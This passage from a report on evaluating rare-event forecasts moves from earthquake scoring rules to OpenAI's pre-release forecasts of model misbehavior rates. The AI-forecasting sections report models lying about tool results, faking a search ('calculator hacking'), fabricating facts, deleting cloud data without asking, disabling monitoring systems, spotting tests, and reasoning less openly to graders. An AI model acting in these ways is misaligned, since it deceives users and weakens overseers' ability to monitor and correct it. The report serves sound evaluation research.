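- Weights of w(t) = 1 / (t(1 − t)) give the log score. For a harmless case, the total is the integral of 1 / (1 − t) from 0 to q, which is −ln(1 − q).

The Brier score weights all probability thresholds equally, so those below 1 in 1,000 receive only 0.1% of its total weight. The log score's weight is about 1/t near zero, so the thresholds between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 receive about as much total weight as those between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

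Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts*, derive the same kind of weights for forecasts of earthquake counts. They recommend a relative of the log score, because decisions about damaging earthquakes involve very low thresholds. If a model expects x earthquakes in a cell and y occur, this Poisson score is

Poisson score = x − y ln x

When x is tiny and y is 0 or 1, it is nearly identical to the log score. It remains valid even if the earthquakes are not independent, despite its name, because its expected value is lowest when x is the true average count. (For misbehavior counted in a fixed number of AI replies, the natural counterpart is a binomial log score.)

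The thresholds also show which users a wrong forecast would affect. Forecasts of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 lead to different decisions only if a miss costs between about 10,000 and 100,000 times as much as a false alarm. For example, suppose a company can pay $1 to check a task that could do $50,000 of damage. It should check the task if the probability of that damage is 1 in 10,000, but not if it is 1 in 100,000.

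### How many events a ranking needs

A proper score favors the better forecaster on average, but luck can reverse the order in any one test. Suppose an agent behaves dangerously in 1 in 10,000 tasks. An accurate forecaster states that rate for every task, and a low forecaster states 1 in 100,000. The table shows the gap between their scores.

| | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Low forecaster's extra penalty on a dangerous task | 2.30 | 0.00018 |
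| Low forecaster's advantage on a harmless task | 0.00009 | 0.0000000099 |
| Average gap per task | 0.00014 | 0.0000000081 |
| Standard deviation of the gap | 0.023 | 0.0000018 |
| Tasks until the average gap equals two standard errors | 108,000 | 198,000 |
| Dangerous tasks expected by then | 11 | 20 |

After N tasks, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √N. Under the log score, the average gap equals two standard errors when √N = 2 × 0.02303 / 0.0001403 = 328, or N of about 108,000. About half of all tests of this size would show a gap smaller than two standard errors. To get a clear result four times out of five, an evaluator would need roughly twice as many tasks.

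The log score's apparent need for only half as much data is misleading. Each forecaster gives every task the same probability, so both scores depend on the outcomes only through the number of dangerous tasks. The accurate forecaster gets the better log score if the observed rate is above 3.9 in 100,000, but gets the better Brier score only if it is above 5.5 in 100,000, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

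The lower line makes the log score less likely than the Brier score to favor a forecast that is too low, but more likely to favor one that is too high. After 108,000 tasks, the low forecaster ranks first 1.7% of the time under the log score and 4.2% under the Brier score. If the true rate were instead 1 in 100,000, the low forecaster would be right, and the other forecaster would rank first 0.5% of the time under the log score and 0.09% under the Brier score.

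The number of events needed hardly depends on how rare the event is. For the Brier score, the gap's variance is about 4p(q − p)² and its average is (q − p)². Setting the average equal to two standard errors gives

events needed ≈ 16 / (1 − q/p)²

Only the ratio of the stated to the true probability matters, and the same is true of the log score.

| The low forecast is too low by a factor of | Events needed, log score | Events needed, Brier score |
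|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 20 |
| 3 | 26 | 36 |
| 2 | 52 | 64 |
| 1.25 | 372 | 400 |

An event that is ten times rarer therefore requires ten times as many tasks. Few developers will collect 52 confirmed dangerous acts, so most will not be able to tell a correct forecast from one that is half the true rate.

Serafini and colleagues calculate how often a test gives a clear answer. In their example, one forecaster gives each of 10,000 map cells a probability of 0.001, and another gives each cell a third of that. They choose a winner only if the 95% confidence interval for the score difference excludes zero. When 0.001 is correct, the right forecaster wins 30% of the time under the log score and 21% under the Brier score. Nearly all the other tests have no winner, and the wrong forecaster wins only 0.05% of the time. Evaluators should do this calculation before collecting data, because it may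 show that the planned test is too small.

All these numbers hold only if the cases are independent. If the agent's dangerous acts came in bursts of five, the variance of their count would be five times as large, and the log score would need about 540,000 tasks instead of 108,000.

The Diebold–Mariano test allows for such dependence. Brehmer and colleagues apply it to five Italian models that forecast, every day, the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or above in each cell over the next seven days. They first add up each model's scores over all the cells for each day. Write d for the average daily difference between two models and T for the number of days. The test statistic is

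z = √T × d / σ

The variance σ² includes the covariances between score differences up to six days apart, because the seven-day periods overlap. An older CSEP test used the same score differences but estimated their variance incorrectly, so its significance levels were unreliable.

The data cover 2005 to 2020 and contain almost 50 million forecasts, with about one earthquake counted for every 27,000 forecasts. Lower scores are better.

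| Model | Poisson score | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| LRWA, a weighted average of the three models below | 2.69 | 0.8421 |
| LM, a version of ETAS | 2.71 | 0.8407 |
| SMA, another weighted average of the same three | 2.73 | 0.8437 |
| FCM, another version of ETAS | 2.80 | 0.8459 |
| LG, a different short-term model | 3.02 | 0.8465 |

The quadratic score, which extends the Brier score to counts, reverses the order of the top two models because LM does best at high thresholds. On the Poisson score, the difference between those two was not significant (p = 0.12), despite the 50 million forecasts. LG was significantly worse than every other model.

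LM gave the highest forecasts, so it usually had the best scores in weeks with earthquakes and the worst in weeks without them. Judging the models only on weeks with earthquakes would have favored LM for forecasting high, which is the forecaster's dilemma.

Such small differences are easier to read when divided by the number of events. Seismologists call the result the information gain per earthquake. LM's gain over LG is 0.925, roughly what it would be if LM had given each earthquake 2.5 times (e^0.925) the probability LG did, with no difference in the quiet cells. In the agent example, the accurate forecaster's gain over the low one is 1.4 per dangerous task.

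### Forecasts of zero

The log score gives an infinite penalty when an event follows a forecast of zero, and there is a good argument for this. A forecaster who states zero is claiming that the event is impossible, and one occurrence proves that claim wrong. A forecaster who is very confident but not certain can state 1 in a million for each task. The penalties then add up to about 1 over a million harmless tasks, and the penalty is 13.8 if the event happens.

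However, the zero may be a rounding error or a software bug, or the event may be a labeling mistake, which is a serious risk when wrong labels could outnumber real events. A single such case would put an otherwise excellent forecaster last. Even without zeros, a few surprises can dominate the log score. HALM, an Italian five-year model, forecast most of the 14 earthquakes well but failed badly on a few, and ranked 17th of 19 by information gain.

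A practical remedy is to raise any forecast below a floor, such as 1 in a million, to that floor. The score stays proper, because forecasters can't improve their expected score by misstating their beliefs, but it no longer distinguishes between forecasts below the floor. The evaluator should set the floor before the test, since it determines how much one unexpected event can change the ranking.

### The gambling score

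Some seismologists tried to avoid these extremes with the parimutuel gambling score, which treats forecasters as gamblers sharing a pot. For each cell, every forecaster bets one unit in total, placing q on an earthquake and 1 − q on no earthquake. Those who bet on the actual outcome share the pot in proportion to their bets. If q̄ is the average forecast, a forecaster's net reward is

q/q̄ − 1 if the event happens

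(1 − q)/(1 − q̄) − 1 if it does not

Higher is better, and the rewards in each cell add up to zero. With a true probability p, the expected reward is

(q − q̄)(p − q̄) / (q̄(1 − q̄))

If the average forecast is too high, p − q̄ is negative, so a forecaster whose own bet hardly affects the average does best by stating zero. The score rewards forecasters for going below an average that is too high, or above one that is too low, rather than for being accurate.

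Suppose a third forecaster joins the two who forecast the agent's dangerous acts, and gives a probability of 1 in 1,000. The true rate is still 1 in 10,000.

| Stated probability | Expected reward per million tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 263 |
| 1 in 10,000 (correct) | 197 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −460 |

The low forecaster now beats the accurate one. Without the third forecaster, the accurate one would win, because the expected reward with two forecasters is proportional to the difference between their expected Brier scores. Serafini and colleagues prove that the score is proper for two forecasters but not for three or more.

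The gambling score can also mislead when each forecaster plays separately against a reference model and the evaluator compares their winnings. Serafini and colleagues repeated their test with 10,000 cells, using a reference forecast five times the true probability. In 33% of tests, the results favored the forecast that was a third of the true probability, and they almost never favored the correct one.

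Taroni and colleagues used this comparison with a reference model in Italy and described the score as proper. The gambling score ranked HALM second, while information gain ranked it 17th. They attribute the difference to a few severe failures by HALM, since the gambling score limits how much a model can lose on one earthquake. That is plausible, but the score is biased, so second place is weak evidence that HALM forecast well.

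The gambling score was also meant to compare forecasters who covered different parts of the map. Serafini and colleagues suggest using average Brier scores for this, even if two forecasters have no cells in common. This is unwise for rare events, because a forecaster who always gives the true probability averages about 0.001 where the event occurs once in 1,000 cases and 0.0001 where it occurs once in 10,000. Whoever covers the quieter cells will therefore usually get the better (lower) score. It is better to compare forecasters only on cases that both have forecast.

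### Checking calibration at tiny probabilities

A reliability diagram plots observed frequencies against stated probabilities, and a calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal. Forecasts usually take many different values, so the analyst has to group them first, and the diagram can depend on the grouping.

Brehmer and colleagues derive the groups from the data. They sort the cases by forecast and begin with each case as its own group. They merge any group that has a higher observed frequency than the next group up, and repeat this until the frequencies never fall as the forecasts rise. Each group's frequency is then the recalibrated forecast for its cases. The table shows the method on an invented monitor that used only four probabilities, each for 10,000 tasks.

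| Stated probability | Dangerous tasks out of 10,000 | Recalibrated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 in 10,000 | 4 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 5 in 10,000 | 2 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 20 in 10,000 | 15 | 15 in 10,000 |

The middle rows are merged because the observed frequency falls from 4 to 2 when it should rise.

The recalibrated forecasts also split the average score into three parts:

score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

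Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who gives every case the overall base rate. Discrimination is how much the recalibrated forecasts improve on that score, and miscalibration is how much worse the original forecasts score than the recalibrated ones. For the invented monitor, the total log score over all 40,000 tasks is 3.3 (miscalibration) − 12.4 (discrimination) + 179.6 (uncertainty) = 170.5. Separating riskier from safer tasks improved the monitor's score by 12.4, and its wrong probabilities worsened it by 3.3.

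The miscalibration of 3.3 may be due to chance. The monitor's forecasts implied 1, 2, 5 and 20 dangerous tasks in the four groups, and 0, 4, 2 and 15 occurred. If the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, deviations at least this large in the same direction would occur 37%, 14%, 12% and 16% of the time. Miscalibration can't be negative, so chance alone pushes it above zero. Brehmer and colleagues therefore simulate outcomes as if the forecasts were correct and draw a band showing where the curve would normally fall. The recalibrated probability of zero is also unsafe to use in future, because 10,000 tasks without dangerous behavior can't rule out a rate of up to 3 in 10,000.

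An ordinary diagram would squeeze nearly all earthquake forecasts into one corner, because most are below 1 in 10,000. Brehmer and colleagues instead space the axes by percentile, so each tenth of the forecasts takes up a tenth of the axis.

On the Italian data, LM's curve stayed mostly within its band, but those of FCM, LG and SMA often left theirs. Apart from FCM, the models' forecasts tended to be too high for low-risk cells and too low for high-risk ones. To show what the decomposition measures, Brehmer and colleagues multiplied all of LM's forecasts by four. Discrimination stayed the same, because multiplying by a constant doesn't change the order of the forecasts, but miscalibration rose sharply.

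The main weakness found in a forecast can depend on the scale at which it is scored. LG's was poor discrimination when Brehmer and colleagues scored it cell by cell, but miscalibration when they added up the cells and scored only the forecast for the whole region. Totals can also hide errors that cancel out. A forecaster of agent failures could get the overall rate right while overestimating the risk in email tasks and underestimating it in coding tasks.

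### A deep network and a two-parameter model

In 2018 DeVries, Viégas and colleagues published a deep neural network that predicted where the aftershocks of large earthquakes would occur. *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)* (2019), a review of the field, explains that they divided the area around each earthquake into cells and labeled a cell 1 if it contained at least one aftershock and 0 otherwise. The network used 12 inputs describing how the earthquake had changed the stress in the ground. Its AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.58 for Coulomb stress, a classic stress criterion. *Nature* reported in a news headline that artificial intelligence "nails predictions of earthquake aftershocks".

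In *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, Mignan and Broccardo (2019) reproduced the result and then tried much simpler models on the same data.

| Model | Fitted parameters | AUROC | Precision at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep neural network | 13,451 | 0.85 | 5.4% |
| Logistic regression on one measure of stress | 2 | 0.85 | 5.4% |
| Logistic regression on distance and slip | 3 | 0.86 | 5.4% |

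The last model uses only r, the distance from the cell to the fault rupture, and d, the average distance the fault slipped, both in meters:

output = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d

For a slip of 1 meter, the output is 0.71 at 10 km and 0.19 at 100 km. Aftershocks mostly occur near the rupture, so a model that uses little besides distance from it matches the network.

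The network did outperform Coulomb stress, but Coulomb stress was a weak baseline. A year earlier, DeVries and several of the same colleagues had reported AUROCs of about 0.85 for simple stress measures. The important comparison was between the network and the best simple model.

The precision column also shows that the models' outputs were too high to use as probabilities. Every flagged cell had an output of at least 0.5, but only 5.4% of those cells contained an aftershock, so these outputs were on average at least nine times too high. The models were trained on balanced data, which inflates probabilities, as it does for card fraud. A log score or a reliability diagram on the original data would show the inflation.

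### Machine learning against ETAS

ETAS is the stronger baseline for forecasting earthquakes over time, and recent machine-learning models have not clearly beaten it. *EPBench* (2025) compares it with four neural networks, including a transformer and a diffusion model. About 90% of the ETAS predictions were false alarms, which *EPBench* concludes severely limits the model's practical use. The networks raised far fewer false alarms, but they also matched fewer of the earthquakes that occurred.

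That conclusion is too strong, because the number of false alarms depends on how someone turns ETAS's rates into yes/no predictions. Using a proper score to compare the rates would avoid that conversion.

Neural point processes allow such a comparison because, like ETAS, they forecast the rate of earthquakes at each moment from the earthquakes so far. *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting* (2026) cites tests by Stockman and colleagues on several earthquake catalogs, published the same year, in which purely neural models did not consistently outperform ETAS. It argues for hybrids that build in known regularities, such as how aftershocks follow earlier earthquakes and how the number of earthquakes falls with magnitude, so that the network doesn't have to learn them from scratch.

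## Forecasting misbehavior rates before release: OpenAI's test on GPT-5.4

Before releasing a model, a developer can forecast how often it will misbehave and then count the cases after release, as seismologists do with earthquakes in each map cell. Alan Chan proposed evaluating this kind of prediction in *Evaluating predictions of model behaviour* (2024), and in June 2026 Williams and colleagues published a large test of such forecasts at OpenAI.

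### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Developers usually test a new model on prompts written to be difficult, or on prompts that made earlier models fail. The failure rate on such prompts is weak evidence of the rate in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues instead use a method they call deployment simulation, which starts from real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model. They pick user messages at random and delete everything that follows each one in its conversation. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automatic grader counts the replies that show each kind of misbehavior, and their share of all the replies is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real replies for comparison.

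Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested and behave better as a result. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, 5.1% of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests.

The method simulates only one reply, so it can't show how users would respond to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

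### Forecasts registered, then revised

The test covered 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as lying about a tool's results. The data came from about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers finalized only the GPT-5.4 forecasts before seeing the outcomes.

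OpenAI publicly registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, about when GPT-5.4 came out. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, the day before it first looked at the outcomes. It measured those outcomes on conversations from 12 to 26 March.

The revised forecasts are a reasonable test of the method, but they came too late to inform the release decision. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives the forecasts for disallowed content that were available at release. The table compares some of these with the revised forecasts and the outcomes, all per 100,000 replies.

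| Category | Forecast at release | Revised forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 47.1 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 46.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 20.1 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 22.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The revision brought eight of the eleven content forecasts closer to the observed rates.

### Scoring a forecast rate

Suppose K of N sampled replies show a certain misbehavior, and the forecast rate was p. Williams and colleagues used the binomial log score for their main tests:

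log score = −(K/N) ln p − (1 − K/N) ln(1 − p)

This is the ordinary log score averaged over N replies that all get the same forecast. For rare misbehavior with an observed rate of r = K/N, the extra penalty for a wrong forecast p is about r ln(r/p) + p − r, as it was for earthquakes.

For most other comparisons they used the symmetric multiplicative error, which is the larger of p/r and r/p. A perfect forecast has an error of 1, and a forecast of half or double the observed rate has an error of 2.

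A count of zero causes trouble for both measures, since a forecast of zero risks an infinite log score and a ratio with zero in it is infinite or undefined. The researchers therefore replaced K/N with

(K + ½) / (N + 1)

This adjustment, called Jeffreys smoothing, turns zero cases in 200,000 replies into a rate of 0.25 per 100,000. OpenAI applied it to forecasts made from counts, and to observed rates when computing ratios, but calculated the log score using the raw outcomes.

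The ratio for a zero count depends heavily on this choice. If the observed rate is 5 per 100,000, the error is 20. Laplace smoothing, another common method, estimates the rate as (K + 1) / (N + 2) and would give an error of 10 for the same simulation.

### Which way will the rate move?

The simplest forecast is whether a misbehavior will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's older evaluation, Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The older evaluation covers nine of the content categories, so three releases (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) provide 27 comparisons.

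| Correct directions | Simulation | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Three releases, changes of at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Three releases, all changes | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| GPT-5.4 only, changes of at least 1.5 times | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5.4 only, all changes | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

The top row gives the headline result, 92% against 54% for the older evaluation. A forum post by Williams and colleagues presents it as a finding about GPT-5.4, but nine of the 13 cases come from the retrospective studies of earlier models. Three of the older evaluation's six mistakes were on extremism. No model in the comparison failed any of that evaluation's extremism prompts, so the evaluation predicted no change each time, which counted as wrong. Without extremism, the score is 9 of 10 against 7 of 10.

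Selecting the cases with large real changes has another drawback, because nobody knows before release which cases will have them. A developer wants to know how far to trust the simulation when it predicts a large change. Based on the published rates, it predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in 10 of those 12. That is still a good record, though both mistakes were for the same release, GPT-5.2.

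### Beating the previous model's rate

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The obvious baseline is the previous rate, which assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. This previous-rate baseline plays the same role as a patient's average seizure rate. The researchers registered two predictions, that the simulation would have a better average log score than this baseline and that it would also score better than estimates based on Challenging Prompts.

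OpenAI tested each prediction by taking the difference in log score for every category and flipping the signs of these differences in all possible ways. The p-value is the share of sign patterns whose average is at least as favorable to the simulation as the observed average. With nine categories, for example, there are 512 patterns, so a p-value of 0.047 means that 24 of them were at least that favorable. The test treats the categories as independent, although one fault in the simulation could affect many of them.

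| p-value | First forecasts | Revised forecasts | After corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the previous rate, 20 categories | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Against Challenging Prompts, 9 categories | 0.13 | 0.006 | 0.047 |

The researchers made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, and had miscalculated the estimates from Challenging Prompts. Both errors favored the simulation. The first accounts for essentially all of the change in the top row, and it was enough to make the simulation look better than the baseline on average.

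The test does not support the claim that the simulation forecasts better than the previous rate. Williams and colleagues say that the other result, that the simulation beats Challenging Prompts, should not be called confirmatory, even though its p-value is below 0.05, because they corrected the analysis after seeing the data. Challenging Prompts was also rather easy to beat, because they converted its results into rates using a two-parameter line fitted to only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 passed every prompt about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, while the observed rate was 11.4.

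Some of the other evidence for the simulation is weaker than it looks. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but mostly because some misbehaviors are always much more common than others. In the published data for GPT-5.4, the correlation with observed rates is 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 when the previous model's rates are used as forecasts. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both methods, and the largest is a factor of 21 for the simulation and 5 for the previous model's rates.

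Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation had a smaller error than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times. It had the smaller error in only three of the other nine. This split repeats the forecaster's dilemma because it groups categories by outcome. The previous rate is, by definition, off by at least 1.5 times in the first group and by less than that in the second.

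The simulation can still be useful for something the baseline can't do, which is to indicate which rates will change.

### Why the two scores disagree

The forecasts for fabricated facts and extremism were both too low. The extremism forecast was worse by multiplicative error, but the fabricated facts forecast was far worse by log score.

| | Fabricated facts | Extremism |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast per 100,000 replies | 127.2 | 1.3 |
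| Observed per 100,000 replies | 322.3 | 4.6 |
| Multiplicative error | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Extra log penalty per 100,000 replies | 105 | 2.5 |
| Extra log penalty per observed case | 0.32 | 0.55 |

If the observed rate r is m times the forecast, the extra log penalty is

r × (ln m − 1 + 1/m)

The part in brackets depends only on the ratio, and it is larger for extremism. But the score multiplies it by the rate, and fabricated facts were 70 times as common as extremism. The extremism miss therefore worsens the score only about one-fortieth as much as the miss on fabricated facts.

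An average log score over categories mostly reflects the common ones. The simulation scored worse overall than a forecast that reused the previous rate, and fabricated facts alone accounted for more than the whole gap. A forecaster could be badly wrong about every rare category with little effect on its average score.

For rare, severe acts, the ratio is usually the more informative of the two, since a developer who expects one disaster a year and gets four has made a serious mistake, but it is also much noisier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) approximates the variance of the ratio's logarithm as 1/(simulated cases) + 1/(real cases). If the simulation covered 200,000 replies, the size of the GPT-5.2 sample, the extremism forecast rested on about two cases, while the real sample of 700,000 would have contained about 32. Chance alone would produce errors of up to a factor of about 3.3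 in nine tests out of ten, so an error of 3.5 is only just outside that range. For fabricated facts, the same calculation gives a limit of 1.1, and that forecast was certainly wrong.

The symmetric error also ignores direction. Forecasting a third of the true rate and forecasting three times the true rate both count as an error of 3. The log score penalizes the overestimate about twice as much, at 0.90 per case against 0.43. Before a release, underestimating the rate of a dangerous act is normally the worse mistake, so evaluators should report the direction of the error as well as its size.

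Neither score accounts for how harmful each kind of misbehavior is. Per 100,000 replies, there were 195 more fabricated facts than forecast and 3.3 more extremist replies. The extremism forecast underestimated harm by more if one extremist reply is more than 59 times as bad as one fabricated fact. An evaluator could set a harm weight for each category before the test and multiply the category's log score by it. This keeps the score proper because the weight applies to every reply in the category, whereas giving extra weight to the replies where the misbehavior occurred would not.

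### A 21-fold miss

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, below the previous model's 11.0, but the observed rate was 35.2.

A forecast can fail because people use the new model differently, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again after release, this time on conversations from its own users. The error then splits into two factors:

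forecast / observed = (rate on old conversations / rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations / observed)

The first two rates come from the simulation, so the first factor measures the change in conversations and the second measures faults in the simulation. The two factors can partly cancel out. With a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the simulation must account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator-hacking miss. The researchers mainly blame a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and ChatGPT's own, which they say they have since fixed.

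That is encouraging, since software is easier to fix than a change in users' habits. But a developer who saw the forecast of 1.7 before release could not have known it was 21 times too low.

Simulating the old model and comparing the result with its real record can reveal part of the problem in advance. For harassment, the simulation gave GPT-5.2 a rate of 37.6 when the real rate was 56.0. It later underestimated GPT-5.4 too, forecasting 36.5 when the observed rate was 63.4. The simulated rate fell by 3% between the two models, and applying that change to GPT-5.2's real rate gives a much closer forecast of 54. But across the nine content categories in the comparison, this adjustment makes about as many forecasts worse as better.

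OpenAI now compares simulations this way. For GPT-5.5, simulated and real rates differed by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. These figures measure the quality of the simulation on a model already in use, rather than the accuracy of a forecast. OpenAI had forecast GPT-5.5's rates before release, but changed the simulation so much afterward that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with the outcomes. Earthquake testing centers avoid this problem by running the submitted code unchanged until the experiment ends.

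In the typical category, misbehavior rates varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although updates to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues sampled old conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones might have worked better.

### What the graders count

Every forecast and observed rate in the study is based on the replies that GPT-5 flagged as misbehavior. If GPT-5 misses half the cases in both samples, the forecast can match the observed rate perfectly while both are half the true rate.

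False alarms matter most for the rarest categories. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 25,000 would produce 4 false cases of extremism per 100,000, close to the observed rate of 4.6. The researchers used graders that OpenAI had already validated, but OpenAI acknowledges that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviors and that its grader for fabricated facts has lower precision.

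Graders for misaligned behavior also read the model's private reasoning. For example, they count a fact as fabricated when the model presents it as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise. If a later model reasons less openly, its measured rate and the forecast could both fall even though its behavior is the same. This is a current concern because OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

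### Looking for new kinds of misbehavior

Because a list of 20 categories can't include a failure that nobody has thought of, Williams and colleagues also used an automated audit to search the replies for new kinds of misalignment. They registered a third prediction, that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003% or more.

OpenAI calculated the threshold by assuming that the audit would always find a behavior that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten new kinds of behavior. To keep the total chance of missing any of them below 5%, each one can have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. In a sample of 700,000 replies, a behavior meets that limit if its true rate is at least 2.86 per 100,000, or about 20 expected cases.

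The audit found nothing new, as predicted. But the only evidence that it can find new behavior is one retrospective success. In a simulation of GPT-5.1, it would have discovered calculator hacking, which was fairly common there.

Simulations before release were smaller, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says they can't be expected to measure behavior rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Estimating the rate of rarer behavior requires extrapolating beyond the sample.

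### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators can't replay OpenAI's private conversations. The closest public substitute is WildChat, a million conversations that Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected by offering free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to record the chats.

Williams and colleagues had each of three models write the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. Forecasts based on these replies had an average multiplicative error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old.

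The forecasts were less accurate for behavior that involves tools or longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most connected with agents, such as lying about tools, as in the rest. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, which include those six, so they probably calculated the two figures differently. Larger errors in the agent categories are still plausible, because about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages.

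Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behavior rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

### From chat replies to coding agents

The GPT-5.4 test covered replies in ChatGPT. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and all use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A few of the 20 categories involve tools, but none covers acts such as deleting someone's data or leaking a password. The median error of 1.5 is therefore weak evidence of how well anyone can forecast dangerous acts by agents.

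Replaying an agent's work is harder because each step depends on files and services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the real files and services could also cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave the simulating model the original run, a copy of the code from the time of that run, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services.

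OpenAI tested how realistic its simulations were on about 120,000 coding tasks from its staff. GPT-5.4 was given a real and a simulated ending to the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra information and 49.5% when it had all of it, where guessing would give 50%. The result may be optimistic, because the researchers had tuned the simulator over eight rounds against this kind of judge. An ending can also look realistic even if the simulation produces dangerous acts too often or too rarely, so the comparison of rates matters more. GPT-5.4's simulated rates of misaligned behavior were close to its real ones.

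The simulation forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the study doesn't compare this forecast with how GPT-5.5 later behaved. The closest thing to such a check came in July 2026, with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI rated the model's misaligned acts in simulated coding tasks from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers acts that a user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. GPT-5.6 Sol committed more level 3 acts in the simulation than GPT-5.5 did, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when staff used the model.

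This is the most relevant evidence for dangerous acts, but it is limited. OpenAI describes the match in words without scoring it. Some of the replayed tasks came from staff who were already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the simulation was only partly a forecast. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks. This is a clear forecast that OpenAI could score against the monitoring of real use.

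Level 4 is for acts that are part of a broader misaligned plan. As of July, OpenAI's monitor had assigned this level only in artificial tests, so replaying real tasks could at best set an upper limit on how often such acts occur.

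## Forecasting behavior never seen in testing

Suppose an agent fails catastrophically once in 10 million tasks. A test of 1 million tasks has a 90% chance of containing no failures, yet at a billion tasks a day the agent would fail about 100 times daily. By the rule of three, a tester would need 30 million tasks without a failure to rule out a one-in-10-million failure rate with 95% confidence. Deployment simulation doesn't help, because it also relies on counting failures.

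A test of this size is almost equally likely to show no failures whether the true rate is 1 in 10 million or 1 in 10 billion, so forecasters need evidence other than failures. Some measure how close the model comes to failing on each query and extrapolate from the worst cases. Others deliberately make failures common, then correct the estimated rate for this.

### Elicitation probabilities

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query may get a thousand refusals and then a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a single reply to it shows a given behavior. Two queries that both got a refusal in testing may have elicitation probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion, and that difference is useful to know.

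An elicitation probability can be measured directly by sampling many replies, but this takes a lot of compute. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens gives its exact probability, however small, without sampling. This calculation leaves out all other replies that give the same information.

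They forecast three quantities for n queries in use:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one reply.

Aggregate risk can be high even if each query's risk is tiny. If each of 10 million queries has a 1 in 10 million chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

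### Extrapolating from the ten riskiest queries

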